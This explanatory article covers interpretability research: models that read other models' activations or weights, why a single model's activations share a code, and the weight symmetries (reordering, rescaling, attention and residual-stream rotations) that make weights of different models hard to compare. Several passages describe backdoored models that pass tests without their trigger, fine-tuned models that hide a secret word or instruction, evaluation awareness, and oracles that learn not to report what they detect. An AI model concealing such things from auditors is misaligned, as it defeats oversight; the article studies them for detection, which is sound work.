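# Why weights are harder to interpret across models than activations are within one model

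## Weights, activations and the models trained to read them

Interpretability research tries to explain what the numbers inside a neural network do. The *weights* are the numbers set by training. Together with the network's architecture, they determine what it computes on every input. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the network produces while processing a particular input. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations, and some have since tried the same with weights. Weights seem to raise a further difficulty, because separately trained models may encode the same concept in different ways. If they do, what is learned from one model's weights would be of little use for interpreting another's.

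### A one-layer example

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show the difference between the two kinds of number:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 10)

y = h₁ + 50h₂

The constants in these formulas (2, −1, 1, 1, −10, 1 and 50) are the weights, and they stay the same whatever the input. The values of h₁ and h₂ are the activations. On the input (3, 1) they are 5 and 0, and the output is 5. On (1, 1) they are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. On (6, 5) they are 7 and 1, and the output is 57, so the second unit is not dead, although it looks dead on the first two inputs.

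*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the contents of the machine's memory. Each weight describes how one activation affects another, so interpreting a weight requires knowing what the activations at its two ends represent. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an image-recognition network. The researchers could make sense of the weights leading into a car-detecting neuron only after they had worked out what the neurons on the other end detected. They then saw a simple pattern in the weights, with windows above and wheels below.

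### The residual stream and directions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + layer's output

Researchers call the running vector the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into a score for each possible next token.

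One can write out the whole sum for a model with a single layer. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The score for each candidate token is the sum of three contributions: a direct one from the current token and its position, one from attention (the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens), and one from the layer's ordinary neurons. Given the text "ACETYLCHOLIN", where the last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". "E" has the highest total because it scores fairly well on all three contributions, though it ranks first on none of them. The top-ranked token is "Mrs" for the direct contribution, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the neurons.

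Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, but it computes that update from the vector's current contents, and the computation can be any nonlinear function the layer's weights allow. A change to the vector early in the model may therefore not have a proportional effect later, so *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns against concluding that the stream is linear.

A *representation* is the way a model encodes a concept internally. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. For example, the further the activation vector points along the direction for "this text is in French", the more strongly the model represents the text as French. Olah offers this as the easy definition of a "feature", but admits that a satisfactory one is surprisingly hard to give. A direction sometimes lines up with a single neuron, but often it does not,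 and one neuron then responds to several unrelated things.

### Base models, fine-tuning and adapters

In pretraining, developers start with random weights and train them on a very large body of text to produce a *base model*. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as conversations or medical questions. One base model can be fine-tuned into thousands of different models. The *weight difference* is the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights, and it contains every change that fine-tuning made.

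Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that leaves each original matrix W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the two together hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many as W. The pair, called a *LoRA adapter*, represents a weight difference in compact form, which makes it convenient to study.

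### Models that answer questions about models

An older tool for reading activations is the linear probe, a small classifier that detects one property chosen in advance. A language model trained as a reader could in principle answer any question a researcher asks. *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, a "meta-model" that takes in activations from an "input-model" and answers questions in natural language. The best-known activation readers now are Activation Oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained on a wide mixture of tasks.

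Models trained to read weights came later. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, posed the task of answering questions about any change to a language model's weights. They attach an extra adapter to the fine-tuned model and have that model describe the effects of its own fine-tuning. *LoRAcles* takes the more direct approach of feeding adapter weights into a separate language model. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, use no base model. Their reader model receives the raw weights of a small transformer and a question, such as whether the transformer has dead neurons.

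All of these readers learn from many examples, but general-purpose models can do some work with weights without such training. Willison (2026) reports on *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab found that GPT-6 Astra can interpret and modify the weights of a machine learning model written out as text. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) argues that the trained and untrained abilities should be kept separate, because a fine-tuned specialist's success is not evidence that a general model can reason about weights unaided. A trained reader relies on patterns that recur across its training examples, so its performance would suffer most if every new model encoded information differently. A general model that works through a short list of numbers step by step presumably depends less on such patterns, though it has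 to do far more work for each weight.

### Why read weights at all

Activations are easier to obtain and interpret than weights, but they describe the model's behaviour only on the inputs someone has tried. Researchers usually give this limited coverage as the reason for studying weights. In the one-layer example above, a researcher who tested only small inputs would record only zeros for the second unit and might ignore it. Looking at the weights would immediately reveal the threshold of 10 and the multiplier of 50. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that weights and architecture together fully specify behaviour over all possible inputs, whereas methods that depend on a particular dataset are exposed to "unknown unknowns".

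The safety case for reading weights is that testing can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass every test that leaves the trigger out. Kabra and colleagues therefore call activation methods "reactive". They cite 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues on cryptographic backdoors that no efficient procedure can set off from outside, so even extensive testing would not help much.

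Even a large sample of realistic inputs can't cover all the ways a model might be used, because such inputs vary in an enormous number of ways (in a photograph, any object might enter the frame from any side), and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ways. Olah was once attracted to the idea that such a sample would be enough, but later gave it up. The weights of the largest models run to hundreds of billions of numbers, but they are a finite description that someone could in principle work through.

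The argument establishes that the information is in the weights, but not that anyone can get it out. Kabra and colleagues expect, for example, that detecting the cryptographic backdoors would take a reader able to run parts of the target model's computation, which is well beyond what theirs does. Covering all the weights also has a drawback, because they include connections that play no part in what the model does on real text. In the tiny transformer that completed ACETYLCHOLINE, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats such connections as by-products of fitting many relationships into a narrow residual stream. After the researchers rewrote the model so that each pair of interpretable parts had its own explicit weight, they could delete the 70%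 of these weights with the least effect on the output and raise the prediction error by only 0.01 nats. Someone who went by the size of the weights alone would spend much of their time on connections of this kind. Atkinson thinks it would be foolish to throw activations away, and sees weight reading as a complement that might catch rare behaviours that other methods miss.

### The claim and its two parts

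*Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, a blog note published by iter.ca on April 18, 2026, proposes a "weight oracle", by analogy with Activation Oracles, and predicts that a working one will be much harder to build than an Activation Oracle. The reason given is that activations of a given model tend to share the same structure, while weights of different models have much less in common and "probably use very different representations for the same concepts".

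This conjecture is reasonable and specific enough to check, but the note offers no experiment to support it. The note is described as rough and leaves out many further issues. Smitty, in *About me*, describes leaving a job at a database startup in December 2025 and then turning to AI safety, so the note dates from the first months of that work. In a newsletter sent soon afterwards, iter.ca (2026) called the project "fractally hard" and reported being less excited about it after writing down the difficulties.

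Checking this claim requires care because it compares the activations of one model with the weights of many, which changes two things at once. If the weights are harder to interpret, the cause could be the use of weights, the number of models, or both. Separating these effects requires four cases: activations within one model, activations across models, weights within one model, and weights across models.

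| What the reader receives | Where it comes from | What the examples have in common | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | One model, or close fine-tuned variants of it | The same weights, or nearly the same, produced them all | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Activations | Several separately trained models | Possibly similar training text; no common starting weights | One reader shared by two developers' models, for example |
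| Weight differences | Many models fine-tuned from one base model | The base model's weights | Goel and colleagues; *LoRAcles* |
| Whole sets of weights | Unrelated models | At most the architecture and the type of task | Kabra and colleagues |

The counterpart to the first row would be the weights of one model, but it is missing because a model has only one set of weights, while it can produce millions of activations from different inputs. A reader trained on that single set could memorise the answers instead of learning to read weights. Kabra and colleagues guard against this by generating new target models throughout training. Weight differences from one base model come closest to the missing case, since they supply many examples with the same starting point.

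There is good reason to expect a fixed starting point to help, though how much is an empirical question. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) tries to predict from a model's weights which categories of data it was trained on. This is hard because weights also reflect incidental details of training that have no bearing on the answer. The most studied of these is the order of the neurons, and the paper adds the weights' initial values, which models with a common base share. Atkinson similarly built a collection of image classifiers by retraining only the last part of one existing network, hoping that they would all use the representations it had already learned.

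Comparing the four cases could show whether the difficulty comes mainly from having many models or from the weights themselves. If it comes mainly from having many models, activations from several models should already be hard to read with one reader, and weight differences from a common base should be fairly manageable. If it comes from the weights, weight differences should be hard to read even when the base model is fixed, while activations should be fairly easy to read across models. Poor results on whole sets of weights would not be enough to tell these explanations apart, because that case differs in other ways too, including the size of the input and the shortage of models whose workings are already known.

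## Why all activations of one model share a code

Activation Oracles deal with the easiest of the four cases, in which every activation comes from one model or a close variant of it. The input changes from one activation to the next, but the same weights process each one afterwards. This is the main reason to expect a single code, in which a direction stands for much the same concept whatever text the model is processing.

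### Fixed matrices

Take a residual stream of only two numbers, a and b, and a final matrix that scores two candidate tokens:

score of "le" = 2a + b

score of "the" = −a + b

Suppose that French text pushes the vector 3 units along the first axis. If the vector was (0, 4), the scores go from 4 and 4 to 10 and 1. If it was (1, −2), they go from 0 and −3 to 6 and −6. Both times "le" gains 6 points and "the" loses 3, and the same would happen from any other starting point. For a row w of the matrix, a direction d and a distance t,

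w·(h + td) = w·h + t(w·d)

The last term does not contain h, so the effect of moving along d does not depend on the rest of the vector.

If a model marked French with +3 in news articles and −3 in recipes, "le" would lose 6 points in a French recipe, and the model would predict badly. Training reduces such errors, most simply by making the model use one direction for both kinds of text.

Similarly, each middle layer typically rescales the vector to a standard length and multiplies it by fixed matrices before doing anything nonlinear. The rescaling makes the size of a direction's effect vary with the model's input, but a direction that raises one neuron's input and lowers another's will still do so.

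This is not a proof. After the multiplication, a layer can combine several directions so that one of them matters only in some contexts, and a model with spare neurons could use this to keep two meanings of the same direction apart. Nothing pushes a direction to be consistent if no later layer reads it. The argument also doesn't favour any particular direction, because rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Still, within one model, what a reader learns about a direction from one text should mostly hold for other texts, so training the reader on many examples is worthwhile.

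### How an Activation Oracle works

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers, much as models are trained to answer questions about images. Karvonen and colleagues used the same approach with a much wider range of training questions.

Suppose the question is whether a film review is positive. The target model processes the review, and the researchers record its residual stream at one layer, say layer 18, at several token positions. They then write a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each recorded vector (in practice a question mark) and the question in ordinary English. The oracle runs this prompt through its own first two layers, and at each placeholder position the researchers add a recorded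 vector v to the oracle's own vector h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars stand for length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 200), then v/‖v‖ is (0, 1), and h′ is (3, 9). The formula keeps the direction of v and discards its length, so vectors from different layers arrive at a similar scale. The oracle's remaining layers process h′, and the oracle writes an answer.

Pan and colleagues overwrote the placeholder's vector. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this after the second layer, the vectors at those positions grew about 100,000-fold during training. Adding to the placeholder's vector instead, with matched lengths, fixed the problem. *LoRAcles* later used the same kind of injection for adapter weights.

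The training set has about one million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before or just after the recorded ones |
| Classification | 336,000 | A yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether a statement is true |
| System prompts | 64,000 | A question about instructions given to the target, such as what tone it should take |

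Context prediction needs no human labels, because the answers come from the text itself, so its training data could grow almost without limit. It also helped when the total was held at 400,000 examples. A mixture that included context prediction beat one without it on most tests, despite containing fewer question-and-answer examples. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion.

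The oracle starts as a copy of the target. For the open models, Karvonen and colleagues add a LoRA adapter to the copy and train only the adapter. They need only one network in memory, because they can switch the adapter off to produce the activations and on to answer the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is under evaluation, points out that the oracle can take in the target's activations because they have the same number of dimensions as its own. This is one advantage of using a copy.

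The fixed matrices are probably the greater advantage. If a direction makes the target's later layers favour French words, it has the same effect in the copy before any training. The adapter then has to teach the network to report what a vector represents, which should be easier than learning an unfamiliar code from scratch. The evidence for this is thin. Untrained copies did worse than trained oracles throughout and were close to chance on classification, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute partly to the wording of the prompts. They also trained each oracle only on activations from its own base model, so their results don't measure how much the copying contributes. Copying isn't strictly necessary, since the earlier meta-models could interpret activations from a different model.

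### Fine-tuned models that the oracle had not seen

The most informative tests use target models that researchers fine-tuned to add knowledge the original model lacked. They train the oracle only on the original model's activations, so if it can also interpret the fine-tuned models' activations, the code must have survived the fine-tuning.

The Taboo test uses 20 variants of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each of which gives hints about one secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", but never states it. The researchers collect a variant's activations while it responds to a demand for the word, then ask the oracle what the word is. The text contains no answer for the oracle to copy. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In the Secret Side Constraint test, a variant of Llama-3.3-70B receives an extra instruction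 in encoded form, which it decodes and follows but will not reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best other interpretability method. Prompting the variant without examining its internals worked better still on this second test, as Anthropic acknowledges in a summary of the work.

PersonaQA is a harder test. The researchers invented 100 people, shuffled their attributes so that a name gave no clue to a favourite food or sport, and fine-tuned models on their biographies. The oracle received activations from a sentence containing only the name. For the open models, accuracy on open-ended questions rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14% for the full oracle, and it reached 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. These figures are low, but the fine-tuned models' own knowledge was unreliable. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly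 but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts.

The oracle also had some success with vectors that no model had produced as an activation. The researchers took models fine-tuned on, for example, risky financial advice, and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt. They then gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions could usually identify the topic of the fine-tuning, about as well as one using a method designed for such differences. Subtraction makes sense here because both models use the same coordinate system, whereas the difference between unrelated models' activations would have no clear meaning.

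A shared base model explains this transfer fairly well. This kind of fine-tuning changes the matrices only slightly and preserves most of what made the original model's directions useful. A variant can hint at "moon" by pushing its residual stream along the direction that already represented the moon, and its existing layers will produce related words. The oracle learned that direction from ordinary text about the moon, so it can recognize it regardless of how the variant came to push along it.

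Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) test this more directly in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned 20 variants of Qwen3-8B on five hidden words, averaged the change in activations relative to the original model, and passed that average through the output matrix, which their adapters had left unchanged. When the variants were giving hints, the hidden word ranked near the top of the output vocabulary. An oracle trained on the original model named the exact word 93% of the time on such prompts. The word's trace was weaker in variants that had learned to refuse, and on unrelated prompts it was sometimes no clearer than in a comparison with shuffled labels.

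All of these variants learned one narrow thing. Such training may add a strong constant vector to the activations, which would make them unusually easy to read. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* raises this possibility and reports that when researchers added a very faint "pirate" vector to a model, the oracle detected it before any change was visible in the model's text. Ordinary post-training changes a model in many ways at once, and Karvonen and colleagues say their method still needs to be tested on models trained this way.

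### Differences between layers

The fixed-matrix argument applies to one layer at a time, because every layer has its own matrices and two layers need not read the same concept along the same direction. But each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer wrote remains in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Neighbouring layers should therefore use similar codes, with a gradual drift across layers.

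The results roughly fit this account. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model, and the oracles classified nearly as well at the untrained depths of 33% and 66%. They did much worse at the very start and at 10%. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) observe that the vectors after the first layer point in quite different directions from those elsewhere, while vectors from later layers resemble those from neighbouring layers. They suggest this is why injecting after the second layer works better than injecting at the very beginning.

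How accurately an oracle can name a model's secret depends heavily on which layer it reads. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested four oracles on the Taboo task. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% at half depth and 41% at three quarters, whereas Gemma-2-9B did best at one quarter. The secret may be absent or not prominent until a certain layer. A change of code between layers needn't be the cause, since the oracle had trained on all of these depths. Either way, someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

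More recent designs depend less on this choice. Bauer and colleagues got better results from five neighbouring layers than from one. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes activations from every layer of the target and inserts each into the corresponding layer of the oracle. A vector from layer 40 is then processed by the oracle's layer 40, so the oracle no longer has to interpret it in an early layer.

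### Training data and blind spots

A shared code lets an oracle read activations, but the oracle learns to report only what its training rewards. Bauer and colleagues attribute some of the first oracles' weaknesses to the question-and-answer data from *LatentQA*. Many of its questions are about details of a prompt that the activations probably don't contain, which encourages the oracle to guess. The questions are also about what a user wrote, and rarely about the target model's own reasoning.

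Their replacement dataset starts with a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Another language model splits this text in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Swapping in this dataset raised the score on the group's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With several layers, text written by the target model itself, and a stronger injection, the score reached 0.435. The answers became noticeably more specific, but Bauer and colleagues describe the gain in capability as marginal and say the oracles still often invent details.

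Surprisingly, an oracle can do worse when its own starting model already has the behaviour in question. Bersia and Gaintseva tested oracles on models trained to hide a word, such as "leaf". For variants that gave hints and had trained only on the Taboo game, an oracle trained from the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained from variants with other words named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained from a variant with the same word only 35%. A simple classifier could still find the word in the same-word oracle's internal activations, and removing the adapter's changes from a group of middle layers made the oracle more likely to say it, so the oracle had apparently learned not to report the word.

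Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model, OLMo-2-1B, with other behaviours. An oracle based on a model with a fondness for Italian food tended to miss that fondness in related models, although it could still detect an obsession with submarines. An oracle based on the submarine model had the opposite problem. They propose an explanation, which they call speculative. One can write each activation as an average plus a deviation that depends on the current text:

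activation = average + deviation

The training answers are all about the text, so they depend on the deviation. A component present in every example never helps predict an answer, so the oracle learns to ignore it. In the two-token example, a constant push of 3 along the first axis would add 6 points to "le" every time, and training could cancel this by subtracting 6.

On this account, an oracle detects how a model differs from the one it was trained on. The Taboo results therefore depended on the base model sharing its directions with the variants but not having the secret. A behaviour that arises during pretraining may offer no such baseline, since there might never have been a comparable model without it. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend reporting how an oracle performs on the model it came from.

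### Fluent answers without support

An oracle produces readable English even when it has extracted nothing useful. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on tasks closer to real safety work. A language model judge rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. Others were specific but wrong. When the target model was working on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle said the model was considering how many eggs two hens laid. On arithmetic problems with answers from −8369 to 2408, the oracle kept predicting 10 or 12.

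An oracle can also answer correctly without learning anything about the target's reasoning. Most of the training examples reward recovering nearby words, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that. The researchers tested for this with logic and geometry problems, some complete and some missing a necessary fact. They inserted identical words into the target's reasoning in both conditions and gave the oracle the activations from those words. It gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and never named the missing fact. The oracle may also already know the answer. On political topics where the target tends to lie, an oracle with no activations did at least as well as one with them.

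The Taboo task rules out both explanations. The secret word never appears in the text, and without activations the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues measured accuracies of 22% to 43% when the oracle answered freely and 53% to 65% when it scored each of the 20 candidate words. Much of the failure therefore lies in the step from the oracle's internal state to its written answer. Asking the oracle how sure it is does not help identify correct answers, since the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement between repeated answers is a better guide. Bauer and colleagues kept only the Taboo answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct.

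Newer methods change the training target to reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description that omits too much produces a poor reconstruction. However, a good reconstruction does not guarantee that every statement in the description is true, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) still treats invented content as an open problem for such methods.

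### Structure that the model does not use

An accurate description of an activation may still be a poor description of the model. The network from the previous section computes its output as y = h₁ + 50h₂. Its hidden activations are (7, 1) on the input (6, 5) and (57, 0) on the input (20, −17). These activations are clearly different, but the output is 57 both times, because changing the activations affects the output only along one direction in the plane, and changes at right angles to that direction have no effect.

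Activations also inherit patterns from the data. If x₂ were the square of x₁ in every example, the hidden activations would lie along a regular curve even if the network had learned nothing about squares. Real text is full of such relationships, and no model can use them all. Some interpretability researchers conclude that studying activations in isolation will tend to reveal features of the data rather than the model, and that the whole approach may therefore fail.

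One concern is that the model may divide up its information differently from the analyst. Suppose the texts are French news, French recipes, English news and English recipes, and later layers use language and genre separately. A method designed to find the most compact description of the activations could find four directions, one for each combination. Each direction would look meaningful, but none would correspond to the separate language and genre information that later layers use.

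This objection applies most strongly to methods that break activations into parts without looking at the rest of the network. An oracle partly avoids it because it starts with the target's own later layers, but its training still rewards any correct answer, including one the target never computed. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality might infer this itself and report it as the model's belief.

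Checking which directions the later matrices read would expose many of these errors, so there is good reason to include weights in the analysis. But weights would not be enough on their own, because one first has to know what the activations at either end represent, as with the car-detecting neuron.

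## Different weights, identical behaviour

An Activation Oracle depends on a model using the same direction for each concept from one text to the next. The model's behaviour does not determine those directions. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same output on every input, and in some of them every concept lies along a different direction than in the original model.

A *symmetry* is a change to the weights that never affects the output. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, write the condition for a transformation ρ of the weights θ as

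f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x) for every input x

Weight settings connected by such changes form a class whose members all compute the same function. A transformer has several kinds of symmetry, and each can be shown with a short calculation.

### Reordering hidden units

Writing ReLU(z) for max(0, z), take this network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

A weight file has to put one of the units first, and either will do.

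| File | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | in (2, −1), out 3 | in (1, 1), out −1 |
| Swapped | in (1, 1), out −1 | in (2, −1), out 3 |
| Average of the two | in (1.5, 0), out 1 | in (1.5, 0), out 1 |

The swapped file adds up the same two terms in the other order, so f is unchanged. At (1, 0), for example, both files give 3 · 2 − 1 = 5. The average of the two files computes

ReLU(1.5x₁) + ReLU(1.5x₁) = 3 ReLU(x₁)

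which is 3 at (1, 0) and ignores x₂ altogether. Averaging a network with a reordered copy of itself has produced a different network.

The same calculation works for a layer of any size. Let y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b), and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. The new weights are PW₁, Pb and W₂Pᵀ. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it, and Pᵀ then undoes P:

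W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x + b) = y

The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with 8 billion parameters, has 14,336 hidden units in each of its 32 layers. The units in one layer can be ordered in 14,336! ways (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 14,336), or about 10^53,363. Each layer's order is independent of the others, so the exponent for the whole model is about 1.7 million. *Weight Space Representation Learning via Neural Field Adaptation* proves that the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter have a smaller ambiguity of the same kind.

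This is a serious problem for a reader that treats weights as a plain list of numbers. If we list each unit's incoming weights and then the outgoing weights, the original file is (2, −1, 1, 1, 3, −1) and the swapped file is (1, 1, 2, −1, −1, 3). The Euclidean distance between these lists is √42, about 6.5, while the distance from the original to a list of six zeros is √17, about 4.1. By this measure, the original network is closer to one that always outputs zero than to a reordered copy of itself.

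Such a reader might learn from files that list the units in the first order that a positive fifth number means the output rises with 2x₁ − x₂. In the second order, the fifth number belongs to the other unit, so the rule gives the wrong answer. More examples would help only slowly, because any training set contains a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Several groups have instead designed readers whose answers cannot depend on the order.

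### Rescaling units

For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weight by c. With c = 10, the first unit of the example becomes

0.3 ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

The number of orderings is finite, but c can take any positive value, so rescaling gives infinitely many equivalent files. Rescaling also makes the size of a single weight a poor measure of its importance. A weight of 20 may belong to a unit with hardly any influence on the output, because the unit's outgoing weight is tiny.

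Many recent language models, including Llama 3, use gated units instead of ReLU units. Three matrices G, U and D produce the layer's output:

y = D(SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) is a smooth relative of ReLU. Doubling z from 1 to 2 raises SiLU from 0.73 to 1.76, more than double, so no fixed factor in D could compensate for rescaling the gate G. The linear branch U can be rescaled. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the rule that multiplying row j of U by c and dividing column j of D by c, with G unchanged, preserves the layer's function. Because the branch is linear, c can even be negative. Reordering also preserves the function if the rows of G and U and the columns of D are all reordered in the same way.

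Few other changes to the hidden units leave the network's behaviour the same. Rotating the vector (1, −1) by 45 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), but applying ReLU before the rotation gives (0.71, 0.71). The order matters because ReLU is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that, with such functions, the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation at this point in the network.

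### Changes inside attention

An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. From the normalised residual vector h at each token, a head computes a query q = Qh, a key k = Kh and a value v = Vh. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives an attention score. The head converts the scores into shares a₁, a₂, … that sum to 1, and adds

O(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …)

to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum over all heads, so listing the heads in another order changes nothing. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, groups of four query heads share one key head and one value head. Each group has to stay together, which leaves 8! · (4!)⁸ orders per layer, or about 4 × 10¹⁵.

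Each head also has a private coordinate system for its queries and keys. Only their dot product matters, and for any invertible matrix M,

(Mq)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M, transposed. Take q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), with a score of 5. Adding the query's second entry to its first gives (3, 2), and subtracting the key's first entry from its second gives (3, −2). The score is 9 − 4, again 5. Replacing Q with MQ and K with M⁻ᵀK makes this change for every token at once.

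The value matrix V and output matrix O can be changed in the same way. Multiplying every value vector by an invertible matrix N also multiplies their weighted sum by N, so a head with NV in place of V and ON⁻¹ in place of O adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream. Heads in Llama 3 are 128 numbers wide, so N contains 16,384 numbers, which can take almost any values because N only has to be invertible.

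Most recent models restrict the query-key freedom through rotary position encoding (RoPE), which tells the model how far apart two tokens are. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and turns each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. If T(n) is the combined turn for two tokens n positions apart, the score becomes qᵀT(n)k. The matrix M now has to satisfy

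MᵀT(n)M⁻ᵀ = T(n) for every distance n

so Mᵀ must commute with every one of the turns. The change in the last example does not. After a quarter-turn, the original key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3) and still happens to score 5 with its query, but the altered key (3, −2) becomes (2, 3) and scores 12.

The matrices that do commute turn and stretch each pair of coordinates separately, which leaves two free numbers per pair. A head of Llama 3's width therefore has 128 free numbers, whereas an unrestricted M would have 16,384. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that these changes, the value-output changes and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of an attention layer with RoPE, except in a negligible set of special cases. The older sinusoidal encoding adds position information to the input, so it does not restrict M. Tran and colleagues know of no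 complete list of symmetries for a network with many layers, so there may be others.

Even the restricted freedom can change some natural measurements. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to how similar their directions are. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that stretching the pairs by different amounts alters the angles between keys, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models that behave identically. They do not dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice, but they object to explaining its success by angles, which can differ between models that compute the same function. They propose comparing two keys by how much the attention scores change, on average, when one replaces the other, because that quantity is the same for all equivalent weights.

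### Rotating the whole residual stream

All the changes so far take place inside a single layer. The residual stream also has a coordinate system, and changing it involves every layer, because each one reads from the stream and adds to it.

Before a layer reads the stream, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain:

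RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h/√(mean of the squared entries of h)

Suppose for now that all the gains are 1. A rotation R does not change the length of a vector, so normalising Rh gives the same result as normalising h and then applying R. One can then rotate the entire stream by replacing every matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ and every matrix W that writes to it with RW. At each reading point the two rotations cancel:

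WRᵀ · RMSNorm(Rh) = WRᵀR · RMSNorm(h) = W · RMSNorm(h)

The matrix that turns tokens into vectors counts as a writer, and the final matrix that scores the next token counts as a reader. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the new network always gives the same output as the old one. *ARO* (2026) stresses that all layers must share one R because they add their outputs to the same stream. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, choosing R means choosing about 8.4 million independent angles.

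In real models, the gains are not all 1, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. Folding the gains into the next matrix, W, fixes this. Scaling each column of W by the corresponding gain gives the same result as multiplying each entry of the vector by its gain and then applying W. The stored gains can then be set to 1, after which any rotation works.

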